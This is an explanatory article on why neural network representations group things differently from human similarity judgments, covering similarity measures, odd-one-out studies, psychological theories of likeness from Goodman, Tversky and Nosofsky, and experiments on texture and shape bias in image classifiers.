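# Why learned representations form associations that differ from human similarity judgments

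## What does it mean for a model to treat two things as alike?

A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers through repeated small corrections on a large body of examples. When a trained network processes a photograph or a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers call such a list the network's representation of that input. Inputs that people find alike often get similar lists. But networks also compute similar lists for inputs that people would call unrelated, when those inputs share a texture, a background or some wording. Research on these mismatches draws on both machine learning and the psychology of similarity, and its main test comes from psychology.

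In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Google DeepMind, November 2025), Lampinen and Greff show photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat, and ask which does not belong. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because background colour and texture count for more in their representations. This pattern appeared in many kinds of vision model, from image classifiers to models trained without labels. It does not appear with every set of three images. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake, and given lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree among themselves.

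Both answers about the fox have some merit, since a fox and a cat are both furry mammals, and the fox and starfish photographs look alike in some respects. To explain how the answers differ, we need to know what "close" means inside a network.

### From a picture to a point in space

Networks compute in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by parameters, adds up the results and usually passes each sum through a simple curve or cut-off. Each sum belongs to one unit, or artificial neuron, which outputs one number. A layer with 768 units, as in the small version of the language model GPT-2, therefore outputs a list of 768 numbers. This list, or vector, is the representation at that layer.

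Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper. In the same way, 768 numbers specify a point in a space that nobody can draw, but where the arithmetic of points and distances is the same. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of units, such as one part of unit 12 to two parts of unit 400, and an input scores high on the direction when its numbers follow that mixture. The simplest direction is a single unit. The word "embedding" usually means a representation that stands for a whole item, such as the one vector per sentence that a search system compares with the vector of a query.

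Each layer of a network produces its own vector for a fox, so researchers must choose which layer to compare with human judgments. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used whichever of the last two layers agreed better with people. For models trained on images with captions, they used the space that images and text share. Earlier layers agreed less well with human judgments.

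### Distance, dot product and cosine

Three measures of closeness recur in this field. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points x and y:

‖x − y‖ = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, so it is large when both have large numbers in the same places:

x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

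Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, where the length ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the zero point:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Similarity measures can disagree when vectors differ in length. In a teaching example, *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) assigns the phrase "cancer therapy" the hand-made vector (1, 0) and "tumor treatment" the vector (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.8. Multiplying the second vector by five leaves the cosine at 0.8 but raises the dot product from 0.8 to 4 and the Euclidean distance from about 0.63 to about 4.24. If all vectors have length one, cosine and distance rank every pair in the same order, because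 ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y). Using cosine means treating length as irrelevant to likeness, which would be a bad decision if length recorded, say, how strongly a patient responded to a treatment.

All three measures add up contributions from single units, so one unit with very large values can dominate the result. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found extreme cases in the language models of that time. In one late layer of a model called XLNet, a single unit out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words. In a late layer of BERT, another language model, removing one unit changed the cosines so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

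Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen text models. On the ten models whose vectors spread out evenly, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 on average, in rank correlation with the labels of the test datasets. On the nine whose vectors vary mostly along a few directions, the margin was 0.055. Most models tuned for comparing texts are in the first group, while most plain language models are in the second.

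### How a model "answers" an odd-one-out question

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. Psychologists have used it for decades. People don't have to put a number on how alike two things are, so they don't all need to read a rating scale the same way. Some sets of three are easy (cat, dog, candelabra) and others have no obvious answer (knife, table, candelabra). Combining enough answers gives a graded measure of similarity. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people keep them together, across many different third images.

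For most vision models, researchers work out the odd one out from the model's representations instead of asking it to choose. They run each of the three images through the network to get a vector, then find the pair of vectors that are most similar. The remaining image counts as the model's choice, so saying that a model "picks the cat" means that the vectors for the other two images are the most similar pair. Mahner and colleagues applied this rule to 20 million sets of three, drawn from 24,102 images, using the second-to-last layer of an image classifier called VGG-16. They measured similarity by the dot product. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the fox example, did the same. The 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues used cosine similarity, which nearly always matched human choices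 at least as well as the dot product did.

### The same facts with different weights

A small calculation reproduces the disagreement about the fox. The coordinates are invented, and no real network has only two of them. Let the first number stand for the kind of thing (1 for a mammal, 0 for anything else) and the second for the colour of the photograph (1 for one background colour, 0 for another). The fox is then (1, 1), the cat (1, 0) and the starfish (0, 1). Give each property a weight, meaning how much a difference in that property adds to the distance:

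squared distance = w_kind × (difference in kind)² + w_colour × (difference in colour)²

| Pair | Difference in kind | Difference in colour | Squared distance with w_kind = 4, w_colour = 1 | Squared distance with w_kind = 1, w_colour = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fox and starfish | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Cat and starfish | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

With a weight of 4 on kind and 1 on colour, the fox and the cat are closest and the starfish is the odd one out. Swapping the weights makes the fox and the starfish closest and the cat the odd one out. Both columns use the same three descriptions, which record colour and kind correctly, so the change comes only from the weights. Equal weights produce a tie, and no choice of positive weights makes the fox the odd one out, because the cat and the starfish differ in both respects.

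A network encodes such weights in how much it stretches each coordinate, not in an explicit list. Multiplying the kind coordinate by 2 makes ordinary Euclidean distance match the column with weight 4 exactly, because distance squares the difference. Copying the kind coordinate into four units has the same effect. A property therefore counts for a lot when the network gives it large numbers or many units. The resulting rule for distance, with its own weight for each property, is the network's learned metric.

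Stretching also affects how clear-cut an answer is. Muttenthaler and colleagues convert the three similarities into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each and dividing each result by the sum of all three. With the kind coordinate doubled, the dot products are 4 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish, which gives the starfish a probability of about 0.94 of being the odd one out. Without stretching, the starfish and the cat each have a probability of about 0.42.

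Property weights come from psychology. As *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts, Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances fit human judgments very well once each dimension gets a weight that depends on the context. The weight a network gives each property can also change with context, at least in models that take images and text together. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test that paired each of 36 images, six shapes in six colours, with a question about shape and, separately, a question about colour. The colour question shifted an image's representation towards its colour and the shape question towards its shape, although shape explained more of the overall arrangement under both. The simple odd-one-out rule can't account for such shifts, because it computes each image's vector without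 regard to the other two images.

### Three things that go by the name of association

Writers on neural networks use "association" between two things in three senses. The first is closeness, where the whole representations of the two things lie near each other, as with the fox and the starfish. The second is narrower and means that one unit or direction gives high numbers for both things, regardless of the rest of the representation. The third is an effect on the output, where changing the part of the representation that links the two things changes what the model labels, predicts or writes.

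The distances between a model's representations can change without changing its outputs. Suppose one layer doubles the kind coordinate and the next layer halves it. The outputs stay the same, but between the two layers the fox has moved towards the cat, relative to its distance from the starfish. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out in full for the simplest networks with an inner layer. Such a network turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters and W₁x is the representation. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any Q that has an inverse, changes the representation but not the output. They found parameters that solved a task about a hierarchy of items perfectly while the items' representations formed the outline of an elephant. Conversely, keeping W₁ and changing W₂ can produce different outputs from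 the same representations.

Braun and colleagues show that this freedom disappears if the parameters are also as small as the task allows, because the training data then fix all the similarities. Networks that must keep working when noise disturbs their parameters also end up with representations that reflect the task. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to networks with nonlinear functions between layers, and again finds cases in which similarities do not reveal the computation.

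A trained classifier can place a fox nearer to a starfish than to a cat and still label all three correctly, because labelling only requires that later parameters can separate them. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) found almost no correlation (0.099), across the models they tested, between accuracy at labelling ImageNet photographs and agreement with people on odd-one-out questions. Timkey and van Schijndel set single units in language models to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the word predictions changed. They found that the units that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that affected the predictions most.

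Two inputs can also activate the same unit without being close overall. For example, if two inputs each set 51 units to 1 and all others to 0, and have only one of those 51 units in common, that unit responds fully to both, yet their cosine similarity is 1/51, or about 0.02. This case matters in practice because polysemantic units, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are common. Conversely, two vectors with a high cosine similarity always share a direction on which both score high, namely their average, but that direction need not match any single unit or any property that a person could name.

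A model can respond to two things in the same way without that response having a matching effect on its output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives evidence of this from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a representation into many features, of which only a few are active at once. In Google's Gemma 2 language models, one feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up while the model was writing had no visible effect at moderate settings and made the model repeat the word "school" at a high setting. Another feature made the model write fluently about hair, though "hair" was not among the words that activated it most. Few features scored high both for detecting particular inputs and for influencing the output. Those that scored high for detection were mostly in early layers, and those that scored high for influence were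 mostly in late ones.

A feature that affects a model's output may not have the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from a Gemma 2 model, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. The effects varied especially for features involved in copying a word from earlier in the text, as one would expect when the word to copy is different each time.

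## How do people judge likeness, and is there a neutral measure?

When most people pick the starfish and a vision model picks the cat, we need a measure of likeness that favours neither side before we can fairly say that the model has misjudged which photographs are alike. One obvious candidate is the number of properties that two things share, with every property counting equally. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that this number is the same for every pair, so it cannot show that one pair is more alike than another.

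### Counting without weights

Suppose that, of the same three photographs of the fox, the cat and the starfish, only the fox and the starfish have brown backgrounds. To favour no property, we have to allow every possible class of these photographs. Each photograph is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes, including the empty one.

| Members of the class | A description that picks them out | Pairs that fall in it together |
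|---|---|---|
| None | Neither a mammal nor on brown | None |
| Fox | A mammal on brown | None |
| Cat | A mammal, not on brown | None |
| Starfish | On brown, not a mammal | None |
| Fox, cat | A mammal | Fox and cat |
| Fox, starfish | On brown | Fox and starfish |
| Cat, starfish | A mammal or on brown, but not both | Cat and starfish |
| All three | A mammal or on brown, or both | All three pairs |

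If every subset of a group of objects counts as a class, every pair of objects shares the same number of classes. With three objects, each pair shares two of the eight classes. With n objects, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ classes, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as much like a swan as two swans are like each other.

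Leaving out the seventh row means giving its property a weight of zero, and nothing in the count justifies that. Most people would still object to the row, because "a mammal or on brown, but not both" looks like a property that nobody would use. Whether "on brown" is simpler depends on which properties we treat as basic. If they are "mammal" and "exactly one of the two", then "on brown" is the compound property, true of a photograph when exactly one of those basic properties is true of it.

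The theorem also has a counterpart in distances. Each photograph can be given three coordinates that record whether it shows a mammal, whether the background is brown, and whether exactly one of those is true. If each coordinate has a weight of 1, all three squared distances equal 2 and there is no odd one out. Raising the third weight to 4 keeps the squared distance between the cat and the starfish at 2 but puts the fox at 5 from both, which makes it the odd one out. No weighting of kind and background colour alone could do that. So any network or person that finds some things more alike than others has given some properties more weight.

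### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) used the same kind of count in a broader attack on the idea of likeness. He argued that if sharing one property is enough to make two things similar, everything is similar to everything else, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties gives every pair the same score. Counting only the important properties might work, but importance changes with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going.

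A statement that two things are alike must therefore specify in what respect, much as a statement about motion needs a frame of reference. Naming the frame completes a statement about motion, but Goodman thought that naming the respect makes the word "similar" redundant. Saying that two bags are similar in being red means only that both bags are red. In his view, "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled".

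Goodman also pointed out that every two members of a group can be alike without the whole group having any one property in common. Suppose one disc is half red and half blue, a second half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. For the same reason, points that lie close together in a network's space need not all share any one property.

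Psychologists had good reason to take this seriously because many of their theories of memory and categories rest on similarity. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agreed that likeness depends on the respects in which things are compared, but argued that the act of comparing two things determines those respects. In one experiment, they drew 17 sets of three figures, in which figure B could be read in two incompatible ways. In one set, B had either three or four prongs, depending on whether a stub at the side counted, while A clearly had three and C clearly had four. Each of 24 students saw B next to either A or C, and listed what the two figures shared and how they differed. In an average set, about 16 descriptions fit the reading of B that matched its partner, and about 5 fit the other reading. The tendency was still present, but weaker, when the students listed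 differences.

Comparing two things also affects which of their parts people match. Medin and colleagues describe a study by Markman and Gentner with two scenes, one in which a woman receives something and one in which a similar-looking woman gives something to a squirrel. The experimenter pointed to the first woman and asked what went with her in the other scene. People who had first rated how similar the scenes were chose the squirrel, which was also receiving something, far more often than people who had not.

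Goodman called similarity a chameleon, and Medin and colleagues answered that it is more like "two yoked chameleons", each of which limits what the other can do. They also thought he had overlooked how useful a vague comparison can be. Someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal is similar to a zebra can guess that it has hooves, even if no one has said in what respect the two are similar. This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is arbitrary, because people's judgments are fairly predictable once we know the pair and the setting. But it doesn't provide a neutral measure, because the respects people consider change when an item is paired with something else. Medin and colleagues also granted that the ambiguous figures alone can't separate an effect of comparing from a more general effect of context.

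### Where plain distance fails

A distance, even one with weights, has to satisfy some rules. It must be the same in both directions, and it must obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going straight from a to c. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted that human judgments follow these rules. He proposed to describe each thing by a set of properties instead of a point in space, and to score likeness by what he called the contrast model:

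S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the sets of properties of a and b. The first term covers the properties they share, the second those only a has, and the third those only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of properties is, and θ, α and β are the weights on the three terms. In a question such as "how similar is a to b?", Tversky expected people to focus on a, which makes α larger than β.

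Suppose a person thinks of four properties that North Korea and China share, two that only North Korea has and six that only China has. Let every property have a salience of 1, with θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, while that of China to North Korea is 4 − 6 − 1 = −3. Only the order of the scores matters, not their sign, so North Korea, the less prominent country, is more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

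People's similarity judgments can be asymmetric. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two groups of 77 students rated 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and the ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country came second. Tversky found a similar asymmetry with letters flashed briefly on a screen. When one letter contained the other, as E contains F, people mistook the smaller letter for the larger one in 17.1% of trials and made the opposite mistake in 12.4%. Still, he considered symmetry a useful approximation in many settings. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are always symmetric, so they can't reproduce these results on their own. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* notes that the task treats comparisons between images as symmetric.

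Context is a bigger difficulty for that task. Tversky asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. The groups saw the same list except for one country:

| Choices offered | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway reversed the order of Sweden and Hungary in similarity to Austria. Tversky proposed that people give more weight to properties that help them sort the items they are comparing. Medin and colleagues suggest that with Poland on the list, the natural division in the 1970s was between communist and non-communist countries, which grouped Austria with Sweden. They suggest that with Norway on the list, the natural division was geographic, which grouped Austria with Hungary. The third item in an odd-one-out question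 may likewise change how similar the other two seem.

Even the wording of the question can affect people's judgments. In one of Tversky's groups, 67% of the students chose West and East Germany as a more similar pair than Ceylon and Nepal. In another group, 70% chose the two Germanies as the more *different* pair. The students knew more about the Germanies, so they could think of more shared properties and more differences. People seem to give shared properties more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. This may complicate the comparison with networks, because people in an odd-one-out task look for the item that differs most, while researchers work out a network's answer from the most similar pair.

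The triangle inequality is harder to test. In *Similarity Component Analysis*, Changpinyo, Liu and Sha illustrate the problem it poses for learned distances with a centaur, which is like a man and like a horse, although a man is not much like a horse. If the centaur is at a distance of 1 from both, the man and the horse can be at most 2 apart. Tversky's example was that Jamaica is like Cuba in location and Cuba is like Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. He was careful not to call this a refutation. Rankings alone can't violate the triangle inequality, because adding a large enough constant to every distance makes it hold without changing the order. For example, distances of 1, 1 and 5 violate it, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which just satisfy it.

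Stronger evidence requires further assumptions about how distances along each property add up. In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati tested such assumptions with house plants, parallelograms, simple faces and bar charts that varied in two respects. They hypothesized that things that differ in both respects seem further apart than their differences in each respect would allow. According to Medin and colleagues, the hypothesis held up in direct judgments, memory errors and decisions about categories.

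Changpinyo and colleagues account for the centaur by using several distances, each based on its own selection of properties, and counting two things as similar if they are close by at least one of them. On artificial data generated from five such distances, a standard method that learns a single distance predicted 72.7% of the similarity labels correctly, and their method with five predicted 91.5%. This shows how much a single distance can miss if people judge likeness this way, but it isn't evidence that they do, because the researchers built the data to follow that rule.

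### Distance with weights that move

Nosofsky's context-dependent weights offer a way to keep distance in spite of these findings. In the usual form of his model, the distance between items i and j is

d(i, j) = c × [w₁|xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁|ʳ + w₂|xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂|ʳ + … + wₙ|xᵢₙ − xⱼₙ|ʳ]^(1/r)

and their similarity is

s(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j))

The numbers xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂ and so on are the coordinates of item i, and each w is the attention a person gives to one property. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to colour means less to the other properties. The constant c sets how finely the person tells things apart. With r = 2 the formula gives weighted straight-line distance, and with r = 1 it adds up the weighted differences. Some versions square the distance in the second formula.

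Goodman's airport example illustrates how attention weights change similarity. Suppose two bags weigh the same and differ by 1 in colour, with c = 2 and r = 1. For a bystander who puts 0.9 of the attention on colour, the distance between the bags is 1.8 and their similarity is about 0.17. For a pilot who puts 0.1 on colour, the distance is 0.2 and the similarity is about 0.82. Goodman saw such shifts as a reason to distrust similarity, whereas Nosofsky's model can be used to measure them.

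A model with adjustable weights could fit almost any set of answers if researchers could choose the weights afterwards. A fair test uses one task to fix the coordinates and other tasks to check them. Nosofsky did this with 16 items in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. He recorded which items people confused when identifying them, then used multidimensional scaling to place often-confused items close together. From these positions he accurately predicted how people sorted the same items in four categorization tasks. To fit the data, the model had to let attention change the similarities from task to task.

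For any fixed set of weights, the distance is still symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the model can explain Tversky's findings only if the weights change between questions. That is plausible for Jamaica and Cuba, where a person may attend to geography for one pair and politics for the next, but it leaves open what shifts their attention. Context can clearly shift attention for pictures too. In an example from *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, which builds context-dependent weights into vision models, people who compared pictures to one of a deer grouped a dog with a horse-drawn cart and left out a canoe. Without the deer, they could just as well have grouped the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles.

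### The weights that people use

Common-sense similarity is a set of habits in how people weight properties, and these habits depend on age, knowledge and the question asked. For example, in a study by Landau, Smith and Jones (1988), described by Medin and colleagues, young children saw objects that varied in shape, size and texture. The experimenter either pointed to an object and asked for "another one", or called it a "wug" and asked for another wug. The children chose by shape more often when they heard the new noun, so part of their preference for shape when extending a noun comes from the noun itself. By the age of three, children apparently know that things with the same name tend to have the same shape.

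Other habits of judgment change as people learn. When asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a typical five-year-old answers that both are round and fluffy, while an adult answers that both hold water and release it later. Beginners in physics group problems by their surface features, while experts group them by the principles needed to solve them. Context also matters, since adults judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when pets are mentioned. These findings, which Medin and colleagues collected from several research groups, make it hard to speak of a single human similarity between two things.

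In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, Hebart, Zheng, Pereira and Baker (2020) tried to recover the weighting for everyday objects from behaviour. They collected about 1.46 million odd-one-out choices on pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. A computer program gave each object a list of non-negative numbers and adjusted them until the dot products between objects predicted people's choices. A penalty pushed most of the numbers towards zero, so that each object scored on only a few dimensions. Forty-nine dimensions remained, and people could name most of them. Some were semantic, such as being an animal, being food or being related to transport, and others were surface properties, such as being red or round.

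People judge likeness partly by how things look, so a network that responds to colour or roundness is using properties that people use too. The list is a limited description of human similarity judgments. It describes an average over many people, for one collection of objects and one kind of question, and it gives each object a fixed position regardless of which two other objects it is compared with.

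### How far people agree

People also differ from one another. In Tversky's study of Austria, 49% of one group and 60% of the other chose their group's most popular answer. Hebart and colleagues gave some of their odd-one-out questions to many people each, and the most common answer matched about two thirds of individual choices, compared with one third for guessing. Even a perfect model of the average person could not predict individual answers more accurately than that. This limit is called the human agreement ceiling, and any network's score has to be compared with it. Agreement also varies from one set of three to the next, which an average does not show.

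Similarity results also depend on how researchers measure them. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which people's ratings of similarity correlated only moderately (−0.588) with how quickly they could tell whether two things were the same. In another study, the stories that people rated as similar were not reliably the ones that reminded them of each other. Ratings of similarity and difference were almost exact opposites for Tversky's countries, with a correlation of −0.98, but the correlation was only about −0.7 for two sets of figures. Goodman expected such problems, arguing that when laboratory methods agree they create a standard of similarity, and that there is no steadier everyday judgment to check it against.

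Human answers are therefore a useful standard for comparison, but not a ground truth. The properties that people weight heavily tend to support good guesses. Someone who meets an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake does well to keep away from it, and knowing about cats helps more than knowing about starfish when guessing how a fox behaves. But for a designer who needs photographs with matching backgrounds, the model that groups the fox with the starfish gives the better answer.

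## Which unrelated things do image models link?

In the image classifier ViT-B, the representations of lizards lie close to those of some plants and fruits. Muttenthaler and colleagues found this link and attributed it to similar texture, colour or background. If a program learns the label "animal" from a single photograph of a lizard and classifies other images by their closeness to it in ViT-B's representations, it will tend to accept some fruit and reject some mammals.

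Most links like this join things from different broad categories. The models that Muttenthaler and colleagues studied represented closely related things, such as breeds of dog, with roughly the similarities that people see. They were much less systematic in how they related things such as dogs and fish, which are both animals but look very different.

The lizard example doesn't show which of the three properties causes the link, because they tend to occur together. A green lizard on a branch has finely patterned skin, is the colour of leaves and has leaves behind it. To separate the effects of such properties, researchers change one property of a picture while keeping the others the same, and check how the network's labels change.

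### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known altered picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made it by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, pass small filters across the whole picture, so a local pattern gets the same response wherever it occurs. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave these probabilities to its three most likely labels:

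| Picture | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin alone | Indian elephant, 81.4% | Indri, 10.3% | Black swan, 8.2% |
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | Tabby cat, 71.1% | Grey fox, 17.3% | Siamese cat, 3.3% |
| Cat with elephant skin | Indian elephant, 63.9% | Indri, 26.4% | Black swan, 9.6% |

The repainted cat gets the same labels as the skin alone, in the same order. The probabilities over all 1,000 labels add up to 100%, so the other labels, including all the cats, together get about 0.1%. The second and third labels are also odd links, since an indri is a lemur and few people would connect an elephant with a swan.

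"Cue-conflict" images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Using a set of them, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet favour texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. Their conclusion has influenced most later work on the subject, including the work that disputes it.

### Polar bears, can openers and warplanes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, ran five experiments on two early CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-19, and published the labels for each picture. In the first experiment, they filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first label matched the shape for five pictures, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. For example, VGG-19 labelled an aeroplane covered in otter fur as a hatchet,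 a nail or a hook.

They also compared the probabilities of the shape and texture labels, regardless of which label ranked first overall. The texture label was more probable in 23 pictures and the shape label in 17. But the shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects and only 3 of the 20 animals, so a single figure for "texture preference" obscures a large difference between kinds of object.

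The next three experiments used photographs of glass figurines, outline drawings and plain silhouettes. People in pilot tests named the figurines and outlines without trouble. Neither network's first label was right for any of the 20 figurines or the 40 outlines. The wrong labels include some of the strangest links on record:

| What the picture showed | Labels from VGG-19 | Property that probably carried the link |
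|---|---|---|
| Glass polar bear | Can opener | Shiny surface, as on glass or metal kitchenware |
| Glass peacock | Water jug, pitcher | Glass surface |
| Glass shark | Warplane, airliner | Fins and tail with edges like those of wings and a tail |
| Outlines of many different things | Envelope | Thin black lines on white |
| Outline of a coffee mug | Sunglasses | Curve of the handle, like that of a frame |
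| Red silhouette of a cannon | Fire engine | Colour |
| Silhouette of a bear with straightened edges | Warplane, stretcher, studio couch | Straight edges |
| Silhouette of a porcupine | Bald eagle | Spines with edges like those of feathers |

Most of the explanations in the last column are guesses that Baker and colleagues made after seeing the labels. The explanation for the cannon is better supported, because VGG-19 classified the same silhouette correctly when it was black. Colour also affected how VGG-19 classified the other silhouettes. Its top five labels included the right one for 20 of the 40 silhouettes in black, but for only 9 in red and 7 in white. A person would take a flat colour as a sign that the picture gives no information about the object's surface.

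Some labels have no obvious explanation. A glass goose was labeled a web site, a glass fox a chain and a glass otter an oxygen mask. Even a sensible-looking label can be a coincidence. VGG-19's first label for a glass tiger was "Egyptian cat", but it gave a glass elephant the same first label with a higher probability.

Image models can link a background to an object even when the object is missing from the picture. Baker and colleagues mention a study in which Zhu, Xie and Yuille removed the objects from photographs and found that networks could still name them more often than by guessing.

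### Scrambled shapes and jagged edges

Baker and colleagues suspected from the shark and the bear that VGG-19 was using short stretches of edge but not how they fit together. To test this, they made two altered versions of each of six silhouettes that the network had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin.

The first version rearranged the parts of six silhouettes, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. Ten students saw each scrambled silhouette for one second and recognised 28% of them on average, compared with about 97% of a set of intact silhouettes. VGG-19's top five labels still included the correct one for five of the six. The exception was the shirt, which it labelled a sweatshirt, a suit or a bulletproof vest.

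The second version kept the overall shape but had jagged, sawtooth edges. Another ten students recognised about 92% of these. VGG-19's top five labels never included the right one, and it often labelled them as poodles, Scotch terriers or curly-coated retrievers, presumably because a jagged edge resembles the edge of curly fur.

This is a striking reversal, but it comes from six silhouettes and one network. The scoring also favoured VGG-19, which had five attempts at choosing from a fixed list, while the students had to write down a name. Scrambling did affect the network somewhat, since the right label was on average 2.26 times as probable for the intact silhouettes as for the scrambled ones. Some of that drop may have occurred because the cutting also changed the edges. Jagged edges had a much larger effect, as the right label was about 59 times as probable without them.

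### How a network can use shape and miss the whole

Researchers have said that networks ignore shape, citing the cat with elephant skin, and also that they link a shark to a warplane by shape. Both can be right, because "shape" covers several properties. One is the direction and curvature of a short stretch of edge. Another is a simple form, such as round, boxy or tube-like, and Mahner and colleagues found dimensions for such forms in VGG-16. A third is global shape, the arrangement of all the parts, such as a camel's neck in front of its hump and its legs below.

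A simplified network shows how the first two are possible without the third. Suppose it cuts a picture into pieces p₁ to pₙ and scores each label by adding up the evidence from every piece:

score = g(p₁) + g(p₂) + … + g(pₙ)

Here g(p) is the amount by which one piece supports the label. This network can detect roundness, because all the pieces along the edge of a circle curve by the same amount, and boxiness, from corners and straight lines. But the order of the pieces doesn't affect the sum, so a scrambled camel gets the same score as an intact one. VGG-19 is more complex than this, but on the six silhouettes it behaved much more like this sum than the students did.

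The same distinction explains earlier results that seemed to favour shape. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs accounted for human shape judgments on several sets of test images where earlier models had mostly failed. The networks were sensitive to very small changes in shape, and to properties such as straightness that stay the same from almost any viewpoint.

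Kubilius and colleagues also tested the networks on drawings of everyday objects. According to Baker and colleagues, accuracy was 80–90% for coloured drawings, around 70% without colour and about 40% for black silhouettes. A network that ignored shape could hardly reach 40% on silhouettes, though people recognise most of them easily. Baker and colleagues got a similar result with their own silhouettes, so the two groups disagreed mainly about what kind of shape the networks were using.

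A more recent paper by Burgert and colleagues (2025), *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenges the claim that CNNs favor texture. They suppressed one property at a time and measured how much a network depended on it, instead of making texture and shape compete within one picture. By this test, CNNs rely mainly on local shape, though newer designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers (the family that includes ViT-B) rely on it less.

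The two accounts are more similar than their titles suggest. Fur is a texture, but it is also made up of many short edges, and VGG-19's poodles show how easily a change to an edge can be mistaken for a change of surface. A network can detect this property from a small part of the picture, whether it is called texture or local shape.

### Larger tests in 2026

AlexNet and VGG-19 are now very old networks, and six silhouettes are too few to support firm conclusions. A September 2026 study in *iScience*, led by Biyu He of New York University with Mugihiko Kato as first author, compared people with more than 200 networks with varied designs and training. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the test used 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories.

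Some of the test pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third kind was filled with many small objects side by side, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

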